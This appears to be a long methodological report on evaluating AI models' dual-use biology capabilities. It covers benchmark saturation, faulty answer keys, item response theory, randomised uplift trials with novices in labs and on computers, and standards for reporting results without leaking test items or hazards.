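A short test of well-chosen items can be nearly as good as a long one. Ai2 found that 10% of the questions generally ranked the models in nearly the same order, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full scores on several benchmarks from about ten questions each by matching each question to the model's estimated ability at that point. Choosing questions this way could make the short screening test before a release much more precise. But the same informative questions keep coming up, so if the test is secret, the evaluator's best items are the first to end up in developers' logs.

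### A ceiling below 100%

A test can also saturate at 60% or 80% if its answer key is wrong or the experts themselves disagree. Land and Bikel use a version of the formula with an upper limit, d, in place of 1:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The limit d is the chance that an arbitrarily able model gives the answer in the key. If d is close to 1, a strong enough model will get the item right, even if it is hard. A low d means that the strongest models keep missing the item because the key is wrong, the question has no single best answer, or the item is too hard for all of them.

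Land and Bikel searched for items on which more able models did worse, which is a fairly clear sign that the answer key is wrong. They applied this method to 114 models and almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled, though a language model, GPT-5.4, made most of those judgements. GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, is the benchmark most like a biosecurity test, but Land and Bikel assumed its key was right because checking it takes specialist knowledge. An evaluator can use the method to list suspicious items, but a biologist still has to check them.

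### How far biology tests have worn out

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how quickly a test can stop telling models apart. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, says that GPT-4o matched the median virologist answering questions in their own speciality. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's later model o3 scored about twice as high as the experts on the text-only questions. By spring 2026, two models had beaten every expert who took the full test. Cai describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". Ho and Berg had already found in 2025 that all the publicly described ones had saturated rapidly, including some meant to test practical laboratory skills.

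RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this problem in the field. The researchers used item response theory to work out what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many of the benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, while others still separate the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

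This combination is worrying because an average over the whole benchmark dilutes those gains. Suppose a test has 300 items and every recent model solves the same 200. A new model then goes from 30% to 60% on the other 100. The overall score rises from 77% to 87%, so a developer that looks only at the total sees a gain of ten points, when the gain on the informative items is 30. Those items correspond to danger only in theory, since nobody has shown that a model that solves them makes an attack more likely to succeed.

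An evaluator can do a simple version of this analysis without special software. After each round, it counts the items that the three best models all got right and the items that they all missed. If these items make up 70% of the test, the remaining 30% accounts for nearly all of the test's ability to tell strong models apart, and the evaluator should report the score on it separately. The evaluator should also start writing new items then, since recruiting writers and reviewing items take months.

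### SecureBio's dashboard and index

SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard covering more than three years, nine developers and over a dozen measures, including VCT, the agent tasks in ABC-Bench and the BioTIER test of safeguards. It runs all the models with identical configurations, and one of its aims is to detect when a test saturates. Readers can see lines flattening near the top of the dashboard's charts long before they would notice the pattern in separate reports on individual models.

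The dashboard also combines results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability. The method treats each benchmark somewhat like a single item with its own difficulty and steepness, so it can place a model that has taken only some of the tests. The index can also keep rising after an old test has saturated, as long as enough models have taken both that test and a harder one, because those models link the two tests as anchor items would.

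An index therefore has the same weakness as anchors. If one of its tests changes or leaks, the link between old and new models shifts. For example, the shorter 2025 version of World Class Bio and the current one should probably count as separate tests. An index also mixes abilities that matter to different attackers. If a model gained a lot in protein design and nothing in troubleshooting, the index would show only a moderate rise. An index is useful for spotting a trend, but a threshold should depend on the test that matches the bottleneck.

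### What the newest models score

SecureBio's reports on two OpenAI models give comparable figures for three of its knowledge tests. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol are from runs without Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

| Test | GPT-5.5, April 2026 checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol, launch candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | About 60% |
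| World Class Bio | 53.2% | About 68% |

The gain on World Class Bio is 15 points in the table and about nine by SecureBio's own count. Both figures are much larger than the two-point gain on VCT, which is within the margin of error for virology questions in general.

The new model may have gained little on VCT because it is hardly any better at practical virology, or because scores are near the test's true ceiling, which could be well below 100% given how often virologists disagree with the answer key. The models' answers to individual questions would help settle this. If the leading models miss the same questions and agree on the same "wrong" answers, the key is suspect. If they miss different questions, there is still room for improvement. Until somebody has checked, the flat VCT score doesn't establish that models have stopped improving at virology.

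GPT-6 Astra is newer than either model in the table and may be better at biology. OpenAI (2026) described it at release as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two should therefore share one ability estimate, however much their scores differ with the safeguards on.

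Anthropic's main evidence on that model is an exercise with expert teams rather than a question bank. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the models' system card, quotes the results. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it overestimated how novel its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for helping experts with novel weapons.

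This kind of measure will not saturate soon, because working days have no upper limit and the feasibility score can still rise by seven points. But graders estimated the 15 days without anyone doing the work, so the figure depends heavily on their judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that the company has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. The first objection seems right. If no one has fixed a threshold in advance, a developer using a scale with plenty of room at the top can keep saying that the score is not yet high enough to cause concern.

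Tests can also become outdated as models improve. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* covers the previous model, released in September. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 was a sequence design task it had introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8.

### Harder items and longer tasks

The obvious response to saturation is to write harder items. According to Mueller, SecureBio is about to release VCT-2, the successor to VCT. An evaluator that replaces a test should run both versions on the same models for a round or two, because otherwise scores on the new test can't be compared with those from earlier rounds.

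Evaluators often find hard items by keeping only those that the best current model fails. This also raises the share of items with a wrong answer key. Suppose 25 of 500 candidate items have a wrong key, and the model solves 80% of the 475 sound ones. It fails 95 sound items and is also marked wrong on the 25 faulty ones, which it answers correctly. The new test has 120 items, of which 21% are faulty, and a model that answered every item correctly would score 79%.

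Choosing items because one model missed them also biases the new test against that model. It missed some of them by chance, so another model of equal ability will probably score higher. It is better to select items by difficulty estimated from several models, and to have biologists recheck every item that the strongest models all miss.

Longer agent tasks are another way to separate models that score near the maximum, because small differences add up over many steps. Two models that get each step right 95% and 98% of the time would look almost equal on single steps. But if one mistake ruins the result, the first completes a 20-step task 36% of the time and the second 67%. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the gap may be smaller in practice, though that ability is also worth measuring.

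Some agent tests are already starting to tell models apart less well. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on ReproBAIT, but SecureBio says it only matched or modestly exceeded the other models. All eight models that Liu and colleagues tested on ABC-Bench beat the median expert. A test can also include far fewer long tasks than questions. ABC-Bench has three tasks and ABLE, SecureBio's protein design test, has nine, so a model that happens to be good at one method can score much higher overall. Having fewer tasks also means that a leak does more damage, which may be why SecureBio reserves ABLE for independent assessments and does not license it to developers.

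### Comparing how models solve easy items

Two models may both solve an item, but one may go straight to the answer while the other tries six wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026 by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested whether such differences can provide the information that a saturated score no longer does.

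In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers simulated saturation with past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and treated an item as saturated if the three best models from one half-year all solved it. They then tried to predict the ability of each model from the next half-year on the harder items, using only transcripts of its correct answers to saturated items. They measured true ability with item response theory. The items came from science, mathematics, coding and cyber security.

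The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and compares the capability they show. The researchers used the older models, whose abilities they knew, to convert these comparisons into an ability estimate. Over 16 models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores. Simple features such as transcript length did not do significantly better than the baseline, and neither did asking the judge to score one transcript at a time.

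The figure of 5.3 somewhat overstates the method's advantage because it compares squared errors. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability, a ratio of 2.3. The baseline was also easy to beat. Since all the scores on saturated items were perfect, it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, in effect assuming no progress. A forecaster who assumed that models would improve at their usual rate might have done better than the baseline.

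Within single subjects, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cyber security. The study included no biosecurity items. Its closest questions were in science, where the error fell from 0.65 to 0.21, but this drop was not statistically significant. Pairwise judging also failed to beat the baseline in four of ten separate half-year tests on science and mathematics, covering early 2024 to early 2026.

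The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On mathematics, the judges underestimated them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With an error that large, the formula would predict a success rate of only 5% to 11% on an item that such a model would solve half the time, assuming a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error, though that change could have been due to chance.

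The method underestimated progress when a new kind of model made a sudden leap, which is when a security evaluator most needs a warning. Pairwise judging also relies on the models' reasoning, which developers often withhold. Hiding the reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cyber security and science. Even then, the method still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

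An evaluator could therefore treat transcripts as a reason to investigate, but not as reassurance. If the judge rates a new model much better than its predecessor on items both solve, the evaluator urgently needs harder items. If the judge finds little difference, that is only weak evidence that the models are equally capable. In biology, the evaluator should run the judge on its own computers, because the transcripts contain both the items and the answers, and should check that the judge does not refuse to read hazardous transcripts.

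### When no expert can write or mark the items

Test writers eventually run out of harder items too, because somebody has to know the answers. World Class Bio is already close to this limit, since experts score under 15% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 68%. Donoughe adds that, in SecureBio's experience, scientists overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. When the strongest model's answer differs from an answer key that relies on scientists' agreement, it is no longer obvious whether the model or the key is wrong.

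The solution is to use tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce, such as designs that a program can check or predictions that an experiment can test. SecureBio is putting considerable effort into such tests, which Donoughe calls promising so far. Prediction tests also stay difficult for longer, because living systems are so complicated that even very good models will get many predictions wrong. The evaluator has to estimate the highest achievable score, however. If two laboratories that repeat the same measurement agree only 85% of the time, a model that scores 85% may already have reached that limit.

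Some answers, such as research plans, can't be tested quickly. A panel of experts can still help assess them if it has more resources than a single exam candidate would, such as a week instead of an hour, access to the literature, and the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The panel can often find a specific error in a plan that none of its members could have written. But a fluent argument may persuade the panel that a flawed plan is sound. To measure this risk, the evaluator can include some plans with planted errors, all on harmless topics, and count how many of the errors the panel finds. If it finds only six out of ten, its approval of the other plans is weak evidence that they are sound.

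An evaluator should also ask whether it still needs to tell the top models apart. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. Once a developer has accepted that and put the safeguards in place, a more precise score on the same capability changes nothing, so the money is better spent on a test for the next threshold.

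The old test is still useful because small models, open-weight models and models trained on filtered data reach the same capability later. Items that every leading model solves may be just difficult enough to show when a model that runs on a laptop begins to catch up.

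## Checking scores against what people achieve with AI help

Question banks and agent tasks test a model's own work, but an attack also needs a person, who has to ask useful questions, recognise wrong answers and handle the equipment. A model could therefore do very well on a test and hardly help a beginner. A mediocre model might still help a skilled biologist who can spot its mistakes. Only an uplift study measures how much a model helps the person using it.

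### How an uplift trial works

The strictest kind of uplift study is a randomised controlled trial, in which the evaluator randomly assigns participants to work with or without the AI system. Talented and determined people then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a difference in results too large to be luck is probably due to the AI.

The participants should resemble the user in the threat model. Researchers can't recruit real attackers for trials, so they usually recruit students instead, and a student paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone motivated by a cause.

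The control condition, meaning what the other group gets, matters just as much. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. Some gave their control groups only basic internet search, while others provided human experts or other software. Suppose 5% of beginners complete a task with a search engine, 10% with last year's model and 15% with this year's (invented figures). This year's model adds ten percentage points compared with the search engine but only five compared with last year's model. If evaluators always compare a model with the previous one, each gain can look small even when the total gain is large.

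The endpoint is the result that decides the trial, such as finishing three tasks within eight weeks. Researchers should register it publicly before they start, along with the number of participants and the statistical test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. A trial then needs about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect.

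A trial can still go wrong once it is running. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Using a frozen version of the model would prevent this. Participants in the control group may also secretly use a chatbot. Researchers can block AI sites on the study's computers and offer an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

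Finding people willing to work without AI is getting harder too. In a study of software developers, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the study likely underestimated its effect. A biology trial that assigns everyone the same tasks avoids this problem, but keen AI users may still decline to join because they could be put in the control group.

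### Who can be blind

Assessors and analysts can be blinded to who had AI, but participants can't, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Participants who expect AI to make a task easy may persist longer or stop checking the answers, and those told they must work without it may lose motivation. Blinding the assessors doesn't remove these effects, because the participants' expectations have already affected the work being assessed.

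Participants' expectations of the AI are a confounder if an evaluator wants to isolate what the model contributes. But a real attacker would also know about the AI and have expectations of it, so the effect of those expectations is arguably part of what an evaluator wants to measure.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial in a real laboratory from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience of the main methods. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

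Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks, which together modelled producing a virus but used harmless materials. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

To keep the assessment blinded, participants submitted samples under random codes to two coordinators who had no part in the assessment or analysis. The coordinators were the only staff who knew which group each person was in. Samples from both groups were mixed before assessment, and most measurements were made with instruments.

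Active Site registered the trial before it began and the detailed analysis plan later, while the analysts were still blind. The researchers also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions had ended, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They did not yet know which group the change would favour, so it is less suspicious than such a late change would normally be.

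Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The effect of AI may therefore have been anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

The secondary results were more favourable to AI, with the AI group doing better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so these results are suggestive at best.

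People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. An analysis devised after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

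### What a trial of this size can detect

The number of people each group needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the control group's rate of 6.6% and a rate of 22% with AI:

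n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1716) / 0.154² ≈ 77

Active Site's trial had 76 or 77 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a rise from 6.6% to about 22%, more than a tripling. The trial used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and the same approximation then gives about 20%. Active Site estimates that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise to about 12%.

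The sample of 153 people proved too small, more through bad luck than bad planning. After a pilot, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If the completion rates had been close to the pilot's, the sample would have been large enough.

Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 317 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. Active Site's participants already spent over 22,000 hours in the laboratory in total. A study would need fewer participants if it chose a main endpoint that more people reach, or scored how far each person gets. But even for growing cells, which 55% of the control group managed, Active Site would have had 80% power only if the rate rose to about 76%.

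A low completion rate also makes it unclear whether advice of any kind would have helped. A third group with an experienced biologist on call would show this. If that group also failed, eight weeks was probably too short, and the trial would provide little evidence about AI.

### The models in the laboratory

The trial began with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The result therefore averages over a changing set of models, mostly the earlier ones. The safety filters were off, so they can't have caused the weak result.

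By December 2026 most of these models were about a year and a half old. Anthropic had since released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had moved from o3 through GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data and describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The participants needed help reading ambiguous images and working out why an experiment failed, but the new test again measures the agent alone rather than a beginner working with its help.

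### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, which built several of the benchmarks.

Ten people without science backgrounds answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, were randomly assigned to work either with or without AI and typically did one long task. The time limit was 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions, five or six hours for harder work and 13 hours for the longest task. The AI group could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude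 Opus 4.

Overall accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI (over 17%) as with the internet alone (about 5%). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and others have repeated the phrase, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, which rose from about 1:19 to about 1:5. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gain.

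AI helped on seven of the eight benchmarks. On one DNA design task from ABC-Bench, the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without. The exception was a long virology task, on which participants without AI scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). All the participants in that task had been given the key scientific paper, so they didn't need AI to find it.

Six of the eight benchmark results come from the same ten people. Their many answers give a good estimate of how AI affected those ten, but a poor estimate of how much the effect varies from person to person.

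### Novices, experts and models on one test

The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. One was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of troubleshooting questions. VCT scores from different studies often appear side by side, though the studies used different selections of questions.

| Who took the test | VCT score | Questions |
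|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | From a set of 60 in the version published in 2025 |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | From the same set of 60 |
| Virologists without AI | 22.1% | Portions of the full 322, matched to their specialities |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 checkpoint | 52.0% | All 322 |

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone and describes the 322-question version of the test. These scores are higher than SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.5, perhaps because the settings or the models differed. None of the scores here comes from VCT-2, the harder successor.

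Novices with AI outscored the virologists by less than six points, but they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the virologists had 15 to 30. Chance could also explain the lead, because two novices worked on each question and even 120 independent answers from people with AI would leave a standard error of about four points. The evidence for the 23-point gap between novices with and without AI is much stronger.

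Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a public set of practical biology questions, the figures were 61% and 42%. The novices had access to the models' answers but evidently rejected or garbled many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

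Novices with AI did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working with a person adds value on open-ended questions. But a few participants found full questions from the exam online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Looking up answers may account for some of the lead.

### Plans that nobody carries out

In some trials, people write a plan and experts judge whether it would work. The study by Gupta and colleagues, published in July 2026, is the largest example here, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some participants wrote a plan with a pre-release model, some wrote one with only the internet, and others wrote one without the model and later revised it with the model's help. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing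 whether its writer had used the model.

The biology results did not meet the study's standard for material uplift, though experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as expert-level. The standard required a gain of at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans, so a model that greatly improved first drafts but added little to finished plans would not meet it.

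The biology part of the study had 139 people, no more than Active Site's study, but graded scores give more information than a yes-or-no result when almost every result is no. As in any trial of written plans, the experts had to guess whether each plan would succeed.

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ten people on a routine task with harmless bacteria. Half had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. With five people in each group, one group needs at least four more successes than the other for the difference to be statistically significant. A pilot like this is mainly useful for seeing where people get stuck.

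### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that test scores overstate how much AI helps in practice. Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on VCT and similar tests, yet the models produced no clear gain in completed work. Experts write the questions in those tests and include the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details matter or when a model's answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see a technique rather than read about it. Over six weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

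The models may also have been too weak. People with AI placed their first orders for DNA-assembly materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA and supplies. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that a reanalysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND found frequent incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The paper also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

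More than half the control group managed to grow cells, even though this relies heavily on manual technique. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, which requires choosing the right pieces on a computer, and models have been getting better at that kind of work. These results undermine the usual account of the trial, in which AI supplies the knowledge but participants fail because they lack manual skill.

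The participants may have used the models badly. McCaslin and colleagues note that people in uplift studies often underuse AI and may not realise that they can upload photographs of an experiment. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation. The estimate was compatible with a large benefit, and people may also have turned to AI more when they were struggling.

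The models' age and the trial's size are probably the most important limits on the Active Site result. Its interval is too wide to rule out a doubling, and the reanalysis identifies a specific failure that newer models are less prone to. But the Scale AI study used models of the same generation and found a large gain, so age cannot explain why the two studies differ. They probably differ because of their tasks, since choosing the right answer on a screen is a single step, whereas the laboratory work needed many steps to go right. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

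### What would settle it

The most informative next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with a current model and four groups: internet only, a mid-2025 model, the current model, and the current model with several weeks of training in its use. If the current model helps and the old one doesn't, the older models limited the first trial's results. If only the trained group improves, people were using AI badly. If no group improves and the intervals are narrow enough to exclude a gain that matters, the tests overstate practical help. Open-weight models would have to replace any 2025 models that their developers have withdrawn.

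A cheaper study could test the link between scores and results. The evaluator would write questions about each step of the laboratory tasks, test several models on them, and check whether people get further on the steps where the model they used scores well. The transcripts that SecureBio and RAND analysed would be a good source of questions. People who get better advice may still not finish the experiment, but if accurate advice on a step makes no difference to who completes it, a high test score should count for much less.

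The other gap is evidence on experienced participants. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but it had recruited only novices. Anthropic's recent exercise used expert teams, but graders only estimated how long the work would have taken without the model. Chan and colleagues argue that well-resourced groups may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement in what they can do could matter more. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise and taking separate measurements of planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

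Since laboratory trials will remain occasional, an evaluator should run its question bank on the exact model versions that participants used in each trial. It can then match a score, such as 50%, to at least one known laboratory result.

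## Reporting results without giving away the test or the hazard

The developer needs the most detail, including any weaknesses the test found in the model's safeguards, because it can fix them. A government needs enough to judge whether the developer's decision was sound and to prepare for the next model. Outside scientists want the method so they can check it for mistakes. The public mostly needs to know how dangerous the model is, who says so and who paid for the test.

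*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who run AI tests, build AI systems or work on AI policy. Technical readers wanted the exact settings, while policy readers had little time and wanted a clear conclusion. The researchers therefore built a website that presents the same record in two ways. When settings are missing, a technical reader sees a list of them, and a policy reader sees the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

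Each detail added to a report carries a risk. Published items can end up in training data, and results for each item show a developer what to train on. A subtotal for a topic with only two items reveals nearly as much as the individual results. A report that a named model is excellent at hazardous biology and rarely refuses can guide a malicious reader to that model, even if the report contains no hazardous biology. Evaluators call this an attention hazard.

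The Frontier Model Forum deals with these risks by sorting information into three tiers. The public gets the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and vetted researchers, also get the full threat model and details of how the evaluator enhanced the model. Exploitable weaknesses and private test items go only to those who need them to act, such as the developer. A weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

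In the Forum's scheme, the tier can depend on the result. For example, evaluators would normally name the models they tested, unless doing so would point to an exploitable weakness. Some experts also want more detail when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim.

This is sensible for a single report, but readers who know the policy can learn something from what is missing. Suppose that 20% of models cross a danger threshold, and that an evaluator withholds details for 90% of those and 10% of the rest (invented figures). When details are missing, the chance that the model crossed the threshold is:

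(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The silence has raised a reader's estimate from 20% to 69%. An evaluator can largely avoid this by deciding before the round which details to publish and publishing those details for every model, except where a specific weakness has not yet been fixed.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed set of rules for what to publish. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report can get full, half or no credit for each. The report itself has to contain the information, even if the paper that introduced the test already does. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a bad test could get full marks if it describes the test honestly.

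The first group of criteria covers threat relevance. The report has to describe the attacker, the type of misuse and the AI capability of concern, and explain why the test is a suitable measure of that capability. It also has to state which scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator chose them before running the test. Finally, it has to give a sample item with an answer, and say whether the item is typical.

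Nine criteria cover test construction and grading. The report should state how many items there were, what form the answers took, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, it should give their qualifications, whether they were blinded and how well they agreed. For an autograder, the report should name the model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with experts' grades.

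The report has to identify the exact model version, the safeguards that were on during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing limits used for elicitation. STREAM recommends testing with and without safeguards, partly because removing them can make a model perform worse. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its model o1, the version with safeguards scored higher, so reporting only the version without them would have understated what the model could do.

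McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and best scores to be the most useful measures of model performance in most cases, since a single dangerous answer can matter even if the average is low. The report also needs a margin of error, the number of runs and the results under any other conditions, such as with different tools.

Under the baseline criteria, an evaluator should report who the human participants were, how it recruited and motivated them, how long they had, and how their test differed from the model's. An evaluator without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

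The last group, on interpretation, covers what the developer concluded and what results would have changed that conclusion. It also includes a forecast of how much better the model might perform within three to six months, as people find new ways to use it. The developer has to report how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed. Disagreements are easy to leave out, but a reader who learns that two of five reviewers objected will treat the conclusion very differently.

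### Three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) compared the developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. The reports were among the most detailed available and dated from that spring, before STREAM existed. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading against their own rules, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

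Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, so they count as 23. Of these, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Reporting on any single test was much less complete. OpenAI's report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

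OpenAI's report shows how an omitted detail can mislead readers. It listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), using an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it, but readers had no warning that the easier format might obscure progress.

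Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others. They disclose that their comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder format of VCT than the model did.

Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning. None of the three reports gave a sample item for any test. None fully described its elicitation or stated exactly what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

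Secrecy explains only some of these gaps. Publishing the number of questions in a test or the average human score would hardly be hazardous, and poor reporting is also common well outside biology. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a measure, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a test. For these pairs, developers supplied none of the settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6%. The researchers collected some results automatically from leaderboards, so their database may lack settings published elsewhere.

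### The latest system cards

Developers now publish more on some of the points missing in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate sections for the tests that inform its High and Critical biology thresholds, and another for "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which decision each test was meant to inform, as STREAM recommends.

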